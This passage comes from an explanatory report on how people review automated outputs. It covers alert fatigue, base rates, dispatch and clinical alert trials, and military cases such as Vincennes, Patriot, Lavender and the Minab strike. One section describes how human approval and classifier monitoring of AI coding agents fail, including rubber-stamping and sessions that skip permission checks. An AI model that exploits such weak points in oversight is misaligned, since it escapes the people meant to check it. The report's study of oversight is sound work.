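For an ordinary office laptop, the software could show its recommendation immediately and disconnect the laptop after 30 seconds unless the analyst objects. A mistake would inconvenience one person until someone reconnected the laptop.

For the nursing station, the screen should show the evidence first and ask for the analyst's own answer. The recommendation then appears beside that answer, with a question such as "Can nurses see these readings on another screen?" The decision takes 26 seconds with these two steps. The software disconnects the computer only if the analyst approves. If time runs out, the software could block access to the shared files, leave the heart readings working and alert a second analyst. That would contain most of the damage from a real attack without cutting nurses off from the readings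 if the alarm is false.

The four spare seconds are a small margin. If trials showed that analysts needed 20 seconds to read the evidence instead of 12, the designer should remove the question or simplify the evidence, because a step that people can't finish in time will only delay the response.

### Using friction selectively

Even a short step takes a lot of time if it applies to every case. Suppose 120 alerts arrive in an hour and each takes 18 seconds to review, for a total of 36 minutes. A six-second question on every alert would add 12 minutes. If the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it would make six errors in that hour. If the question exposes half of them, reviewers would spend the extra 12 minutes to catch three errors.

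Suppose the question appears only for the 24 alerts with the lowest confidence, and these contain 60 per cent of the errors. Answering it would take less than two and a half minutes in total and catch an average of 1.8 errors, three times as many per minute as asking it for every alert. If the confidence scores did not separate right outputs from wrong ones, those 24 alerts would contain only a fifth of the errors, and the question would catch an average of 0.6. An organisation should therefore test the scores on past cases before using them to decide where to add friction.

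Less frequent questions may also be less likely to become routine, though none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that. But reviewers may take the absence of a question as a sign that an output is safe, and errors made with high confidence would then pass even more easily. Asking the question on a few randomly chosen high-confidence cases would help reduce this risk, though it would take some extra time.

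High-stakes cases should have the extra step even when the aid is confident, and the rule that identifies those cases should not depend on the aid's output. If the security software mistook the nursing station for an office laptop, a rule based on that label would skip the question when the analyst needed it. The hospital's equipment register would be a better basis for the rule.

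## Alert volume, false alarms and rare errors

The outputs reviewers have already seen affect how they treat the next one. A reviewer who has just dismissed 20 false alarms will probably look less closely at the next alert. Reviewers may also be slow to recognise a real emergency if they have not seen one for months.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose software screens 1,000 cases, of which 1 per cent are emergencies. It flags 95 per cent of the emergencies and 5 per cent of the non-emergencies. On average, the reviewer receives 9.5 true alerts and 49.5 false ones, so only about 16 per cent of alerts are correct. The software classifies 95 per cent of cases correctly, but non-emergencies outnumber emergencies by 99 to 1, so even a 5 per cent error rate among them produces most of the alerts. If 10 per cent of cases were emergencies, about 68 per cent of the same software's alerts would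 be correct.

The software is far more reliable when it raises no alert. This happens in 941 cases, of which on average only 0.5 are emergencies, or about one in 1,900. A reviewer can therefore be right to doubt most alerts and still trust the software when it raises none.

### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

The researcher Joachim Meyer called these two kinds of trust compliance and reliance. Compliance is responding to an alert, and reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, is assuming that all is well when there is no alert. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because people who know that an aid misses problems have to keep watching the raw data.

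In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched for camouflaged targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no failure alerts and another had perfect alerts. Two more groups had alerts that were 60 per cent reliable, with mostly false alarms in one group and mostly misses in the other. The pilots in these two groups knew which kind of error to expect.

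| Measure | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at gauges (not busy) | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before first look at gauges (busy) | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Time to respond to a failure (busy) | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Failures detected (busy) | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots whose alert system missed some failures watched the gauges more, but still looked promptly when an alert sounded. Pilots who got many false alarms took almost as long to look as pilots with no alerts. After looking, they spent about seven more seconds on the gauges before responding, which Wickens and colleagues interpret as checking that the alert was true. This check is sensible when alerts are often false, but the delay before looking only loses time.

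The two effects were not completely separate. Pilots whose aid gave many false alarms but rarely missed anything still watched the gauges about twice as much as pilots with perfect alerts. False alarms may therefore also make people distrust an aid when it is silent. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### When an aid stops helping

When busy, pilots with either imperfect aid detected fewer failures than pilots with no aid. In a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon concluded that an aid stops being useful when its reliability falls below about 70 per cent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75 per cent, and warns that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

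A single accuracy percentage is a poor guide when real events are rare. In the example of 1,000 cases, software that never raised an alert would be right 99 per cent of the time but useless. The threshold must also depend on how well people perform without the software.

A good aid does not guarantee a good result. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people decided whether a signal was present with help from an aid whose sensitivity (d′) was 3, which means it is right about 93 per cent of the time if it has no bias towards either answer. The aid also stated how certain it was. People still combined its judgements with their own inefficiently, mainly because they used the aid too little. Their performance was close to that of the worst strategy the researchers had modelled, and pairs of people working together did much better.

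### Missing what rarely appears

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent of the images did.

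Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30 per cent of a set of cancers when these were mixed into ordinary screening cases, but 12 per cent of the same cancers when cancer was common. The rarity of a particular kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A reviewer who is good at catching an aid's usual mistakes might therefore still miss an unusual one.

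Researchers first explained the tendency to miss rare targets as a shift in criterion, in which people who rarely find anything become readier to answer "nothing there". Eye tracking later showed that people often never look directly at the rare target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested mind wandering as another cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays, and reported after a quarter of the trials whether their minds had been on the task. Mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity in most of the analyses. This fits the boredom explanation of the vigilance decrement, though people may not always report their own lapses accurately.

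The effect has proved hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

A person checking a decision aid is looking for its mistakes, which are rare. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which software drew boxes around possible targets. As the software became more accurate, people made better decisions overall but were more likely to accept a box that was wrong.

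A more accurate aid can still be much safer, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If Wolfe and colleagues' percentages applied to review, a reviewer would catch 93 per cent of the errors from an aid that was wrong half of the time, but only 70 per cent from an aid that was wrong 1 per cent of the time. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would miss 35 errors from the first aid and three from the second. A catch rate measured in a trial with many errors may therefore not hold when errors are rare.

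### Repeated reminders in clinics

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond to a smaller share of alerts as they become more numerous, more repetitive or more often false. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for its causes in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians' software issued almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

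Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with a 30 per cent relative drop in acceptance for each additional reminder. If a clinician accepted 20 per cent of reminders at three per visit, the same rate of decline would reduce acceptance to 14 per cent at four and just under 10 per cent at five. The number accepted per visit would fall from 0.60 with three reminders to 0.49 with five, so the extra reminders would lead to less recommended care.

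About a quarter of reminders were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, and acceptance was also 10 per cent lower, in relative terms, for each five-percentage-point increase in that share. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which suggests that clinicians were not simply becoming used to them. But in another study that Ancker and colleagues mention, the response rate to a trial-recruitment alert fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks, so habituation may depend on the alert.

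These results compare different clinicians, so they don't prove that adding a reminder would change anyone's behaviour. A clinician with more complicated patients would receive more reminders and might have better reasons to refuse them. A repeated reminder is also often one the clinician has already considered and rejected, so ignoring it saves time. Acceptance rates alone don't show whether clinicians ignore reminders for this reason or because of fatigue.

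### A cardiac arrest detector in Copenhagen

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, measured how alerts affected dispatchers' decisions on real calls. Software analysed the speech in emergency calls to Copenhagen's ambulance service and every second updated the probability of a cardiac arrest. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher a prominent alert or hid it. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

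The main analysis covered 654 flagged calls about confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5 per cent when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They were also no faster when they saw it, recognising arrests about 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one. They may have kept asking questions until they were convinced themselves.

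Dispatchers without the alert missed only 32 of 336 cardiac arrests, which left little room for improvement. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, more than even perfect compliance could have produced. The result is compatible with both no benefit and a gain of six percentage points.

Most alerts were also false. Only 0.7 per cent of calls concerned a cardiac arrest that the ambulance crew had not witnessed, and 17.8 per cent of alerts were right, close to the figure in the example of 1,000 cases. Alerts that contradicted the dispatcher, and so could have changed a decision, were right only about 3 per cent of the time. Across both groups, the software flagged 54 arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise, and gave 1,519 false alerts on calls to which dispatchers had not already sent a full cardiac arrest response.

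The software found more arrests than dispatchers did mainly because it had a lower threshold for flagging a call. It flagged 85.0 per cent of arrests and 2.6 per cent of other calls, which gives a d′ of about 3.0. Dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent of arrests and wrongly suspected an arrest in 0.4 per cent of other calls, which gives a d′ of about 3.4. These estimates assume normal curves, as the theory does, but they provide no evidence that the software was better at telling arrests from other emergencies.

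Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts, and say that more training and fewer false alerts might help. Full compliance would have meant about 28 extra emergency responses for each extra arrest recognised, and 2.7 per cent more emergency dispatches overall. That seems a modest increase if even a few of those patients would have survived, so dispatchers may have been wrong to ignore the alerts even if they had good reason to doubt each one.

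### Ranking patients who are already waiting

A Swedish trial gave dispatchers advice only when they had to choose between patients. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 occasions when several low-priority patients were waiting for one available ambulance. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button, and in a random half of cases, software then marked the patient at highest risk.

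Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient, as judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3 per cent of cases with the software's advice and 62.5 per cent without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7 per cent. Dispatchers followed the advice 80.9 per cent of the time. If they had always followed it, they would have sent the ambulance to the sickest patient in 72.2 per cent of cases. A colour showed whether the software's confidence was high or low. High-confidence advice was right more often, but dispatchers followed both kinds about equally often.

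The advice may have had more influence than the Copenhagen alerts because dispatchers had asked for it, had to choose someone anyway, and did not need to send an extra ambulance to follow it. But the benefit is uncertain. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues say that even a different random seed for filling in missing data could make it non-significant. Some dispatchers also seem to have pressed the button again when they received no advice.

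Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found only these two randomised trials among 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven of the other studies developed models on past data, and none of those eleven tested its model on independent data from elsewhere. Ambulance staff also have doubts. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency clinicians, who worried about unreliable technology and disruption to their work.

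### Security alerts and requests from AI agents

Security operations centres, where analysts monitor an organisation's computers for attacks, face even lower base rates. Suppose one in 10,000 events is malicious, and software flags 95 per cent of malicious events and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. A million events would produce 95 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 55 hours, and fewer than one in ten would be true.

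Companies now also ask people to approve the actions of AI agents, such as running a command or deleting a file. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that this works badly because "humans are not terribly consistent" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He compared such approvals to hospital alarms that staff learn to ignore, and predicted that people who approve actions repeatedly will "pretty quickly" do a poor job (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI agent services and would benefit from removing human checkpoints.

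Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they may review plans more carefully than permission requests, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

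In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session.

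Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, only slightly more than the 89.0 per cent stopped by the classifier alone. Testers rejected six of the 116 commands the classifier missed (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of those it caught, which suggests that some of the same commands were difficult for both people and the classifier.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agent run without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The published results don't show how long testers spent on each request or how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked.

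Many users avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Some hospital wards have similarly disabled alarms on purpose, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review in which 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects.

### Reducing the number of alerts

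Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but causes more misses. For the software in the example of 1,000 cases, signal detection theory gives these results:

| Share of harmless cases flagged | True alerts (of 10 emergencies) | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1% | 8.3 | 9.9 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 5.8 | 1.0 | 85% |

The best threshold depends on how reviewers respond. If they act on 90 per cent of true alerts at the middle setting, they deal with 7.5 emergencies. They would deal with fewer at the loosest setting if the extra false alarms led them to act on less than 79 per cent of true alerts. The strictest setting misses so many emergencies that someone would have to watch the raw data, as the pilots with miss-prone alerts did.

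Removing repeated alerts is probably safer than raising the threshold, because the reviewer has already seen the information. In the clinics Ancker and colleagues studied, removing repeats would have cut reminders by about a quarter. The software should still repeat an alert if something relevant changes, such as a test result. Security software can also combine 40 alerts from one infected computer into a single incident, but an analyst who closes the incident could also dismiss an unrelated attack among the 40.

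Software can also learn which alerts a person usually ignores and stop showing them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that both this and sorting alerts into tiers by severity have proved feasible at single sites. But software that learns only from what people ignore would also hide the alerts they were wrong to ignore, so its designers need to know which alerts were correct.

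Ranking by stakes directs reviewers' limited attention to where errors would do the most harm. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends pausing AI agents for human approval only before high-risk actions, and warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. It also says reviewers need to see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. As in the nursing-station example, the ranking should not rely on the AI's own labels.

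The timing of an interruption can matter as much as its content. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. An alert about a drug dose would be more useful while the doctor is choosing the dose.

Claude Code's new default removes most interruptions by letting the classifier decide whether to block an action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Dangerous actions should be more common in those sessions, so people may notice them more easily. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

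## What happened in military operations

Armed forces usually require a person to approve the use of lethal force, so people have long reviewed computer outputs in situations where a single error can kill hundreds. In five cases between 1988 and 2026, that review failed, nearly failed or may have been too brief to catch errors. Official investigators published findings on two of these cases, the aircraft shot down by the USS Vincennes and those shot down by Patriot missile batteries. For the other three (the Lavender system in Gaza, the strike on a school in Minab and a false report about a Chinese ship), most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists.

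### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, found from the system's recordings that the aircraft was climbing and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But crew members in the ship's control room reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

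The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, so the crew initially labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". One operator then reported a military transponder code. The equipment picked up replies from the area the operator had marked on the screen. The marker did not move with the airliner, so the code probably came from a military aircraft still at the airport.

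The display also made it easy to get the altitude wrong. The officers' large shared screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. To learn whether it was climbing, someone had to call up its altitude on a small readout, remember the number and compare it with a later one. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma's 2001 paper, *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters*, discusses another possible source of the error. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number later referred to a different aircraft, so anyone who entered it would have seen accurate data about the wrong plane.

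Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats and turning sharply at high speed. Intelligence officers had warned of a possible attack, and an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark a year earlier. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but a crew member who checked the airline timetable found no match for the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

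Fogarty concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have played a major part, and described an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". Some of the students in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment similarly misremembered contrary readings. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that later investigators, including *Newsweek*'s own, also blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

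The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. This is the best comparison available, but the Sides was not in the gun battle and its captain did not have to decide whether to fire, so it can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the fighting. The Pentagon's review of the investigation recommended looking at ways to show altitude on the large screens. An arrow marked "climbing" would have spared the crew from comparing altitude readings in their heads, though people already convinced that they faced an F-14 might have explained the arrow away.

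### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and can fire at them. An operator must approve each engagement in its semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew intervenes, an example of management by exception.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading for the battery. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

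The crew had little contrary evidence. A working transponder would have identified the Tornado as friendly, but the battery received no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. British investigators criticised the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles as too broad, and found that training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

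On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case the threat was real. The officer meant only to prepare for a decision about firing, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. An on-screen message such as "launchers will fire when ready" might have prevented this, consistent with Olson's argument about showing pilots the side effects of a command.

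In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the war in Iraq involved nine ballistic missile engagements and 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. If the software had detected all nine missiles but mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 5,000 sorties, it would have been right about friendly aircraft 99.98 per cent of the time, yet about eight of its 17 missile warnings would have been false.

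The task force also blamed poor identification equipment and weak links between Patriot and other units. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, put more weight on how the Army had prepared its crews. In *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, he argued that routine drills had not given crews the expertise to supervise such a complex system. He also argued that it was unrealistic to expect them to stay vigilant for long periods and then take over instantly.

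### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report drew on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a manual check of a sample had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the report's description of personnel as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions.

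If the 10 per cent error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly. Confirming a target's sex would catch only the women among them, because it doesn't show whether a man is a militant. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in ways similar to militants. Most of these people would probably pass the check. A longer review would help only if it used different evidence, such as who was currently using the phone.

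The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides could be partly right, since the rules don't establish how long officers spent on each review at the height of the bombing. The 20-second checks the officers reported might also have been only one step in a longer process, although they described little else.

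Later reporting also complicates the claim that officers checked only a target's sex. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2024 that the military had at first required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, then cut this to one at the start of the war. It also reported a soldier's account that some personnel attacked people without corroborating the predictions at all. If these reports are accurate, practice may have varied between units, and neither the 20-second figure nor the official rule describes every review.

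The public evidence does not include the screen officers saw, records of how long they spent on each target, or the share of Lavender's outputs they rejected, so it can't show how often officers overlooked evidence in front of them. The Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky and colleagues' experiments were wary of AI-generated intelligence, but they were not approving dozens of real targets a day.

### The school in Minab

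On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

US military databases listed the school in Minab as a facility of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The school was once inside a naval base's compound, but satellite images showed that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2018, a football pitch and playground markings were visible.

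The military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports and helps staff build target lists. Bloomberg's sources, who took part in an internal Pentagon review, said that Maven included the school among its recommended targets. Maven had apparently inherited the old label. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the site would probably have come from a list that the military had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. On that account, Maven passed on an error that people had left in the database and did not itself mistake the school for a base.

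The published accounts don't include how long anyone spent reviewing the site. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and planners had probably chosen many of the targets in advance. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time available to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small".

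News reports describe two different failures of review. In one, CNN's sources said that the platform used to develop targets displayed warnings that the intelligence was out of date and needed checking again. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. If that is right, commanders knew that a check was due and chose to overrule the system rather than defer to it.

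The other failure, which Bloomberg reported, was that information never reached the people choosing targets. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) explains that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. They relied on the lack of an alert, as people do when they commit omission errors. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) also relays the officials' conclusion that reliance on AI was one of several preventable failures.

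Both accounts can be true, because a warning that a file is old is much less informative than a note that the building is a school. If hundreds of targets carried the same age warning, it did little to help commanders find the few that had become dangerous to strike, while the analyst's note would have identified this one.

A shortage of staff may also have made ignoring the warnings seem necessary. For example, if 300 of the 1,000 targets each needed 30 minutes of re-checking, 50 analysts could finish in three hours, but five would need 30 hours. According to The Decoder, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence, but also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades.

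The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. Bloomberg reported that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. The Intercept (2026) reports that a separate Pentagon centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. A better display could have shown commanders the analyst's note, but they would still have needed staff to look into it.

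### Changes to Maven and the unpublished inquiry

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The military also added more open-source intelligence about civilian activity near targets and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

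These changes address the failure Bloomberg described better than the one CNN described. A flag reading "2018 image shows a playground" would have given commanders a specific reason to stop. But commanders who had bypassed one warning could bypass another, especially if the new checks flagged so many harmless discrepancies that staff learned to dismiss them. A rule that a flagged target stays off the list until a named person resolves the conflict would be harder to ignore. It would also delay some strikes on valid targets, so the military would need to know how many of its flags are right.

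Maven still can't correct outdated entries in the military's main intelligence databases. If an analyst spots a mistake through Maven but nobody updates the original record, the error could return the next time someone uses that record. Maven also can't compare a target with evidence it has no access to, so the new checks would have found the 2019 note only if someone had connected Maven to the tool that held it.

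Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The later changes show that software could do some of the checking that staff had reportedly expected from it, but they don't contradict Palantir's statement, since a company can add a safeguard that its contract never required. Before the strike, Palantir and military staff seem to have had different ideas about whose job the checking was.

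Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on every strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call at Minab. Nobody has reported that the software launched the attack. The officials' statement settles who had authority, but a commander can have that authority without examining any evidence about the target.

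Lawmakers said the Pentagon's investigator submitted an initial report to Central Command in April. A US official told CNN that the delay since then was needed to look further into failures that went back years. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the November midterm elections. O'Connor reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November. The military has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

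### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of an intelligence report prepared with AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The intelligence report had circulated across the military and claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. One source called it "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the cargo was.

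An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse a ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials then discovered the mistake and called off the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that Central Command did not immediately comment.

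Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, but notes that CNN's report doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error came to light. The analyst may have accepted the chatbot's answer without reading the manifest, or read the manifest and misunderstood it too. The published accounts also don't describe the chatbot's display or how much time the analyst had.

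The format of the report may have mattered more than the analyst's screen. In *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, a post on the blog Liberty Beats News, Brittiney V (2026) recounts that the analyst used AI a second time to turn the chatbot's conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Officers who received it would have seen a familiar kind of document that normally reflects an analyst's judgement, so they had less reason to check it than if the first line had read "cargo identified by a chatbot, not confirmed". Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that poor analysts have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

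Someone caught this error in time. A ship takes hours or days to cross a region, so reviewers had more time than the Patriot crew, who had one minute.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the system's output right? | Where the contrary evidence was | What happened in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Yes, on the aircraft's altitude and civilian code | On the ship's own consoles | Crew reported the opposite of the data |
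| Patriot | No | Mostly beyond the crews' reach | A crew accepted a wrong classification; launchers in automatic mode fired |
| Lavender | Wrong about 10% of the time, by officers' accounts | In other intelligence about each person | Sources and the military disagree |
| Minab | No, it repeated an old label | In satellite images and an unconnected tool | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings |
| Chinese ship | No | Not reported | An analyst passed on the error, and officials later caught it |

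Patriot is the case people cite most often as automation bias, and the crews' trust in the software fits the term. But Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors as automation bias when no contrary evidence was available, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had almost none. The crew could, however, have waited. Lavender would be a stronger example if the officers' account is typical, because other intelligence existed and they describe approving targets without consulting it. The Chinese ship also fits if the analyst could have checked the manifest but did not.

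The Vincennes case is closer to the reverse, since the crew would have saved 290 lives by believing the computer. It was not quite algorithm aversion, though, because nobody in Fogarty's account rejected the Aegis data as unreliable. Crew members thought they were reporting what the system showed, and the military transponder code that misled them also came through the ship's equipment. Making people more sceptical of automation would have been the wrong remedy for this crew, although it might have helped the Patriot operators.

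At Minab, commanders failed by bypassing the warnings, and staff failed by expecting Maven to issue them. Training staff not to assume all was well when Maven gave no warning might have helped them, but it would have done little for commanders who already knew that the intelligence was old.

### How little the cases prove

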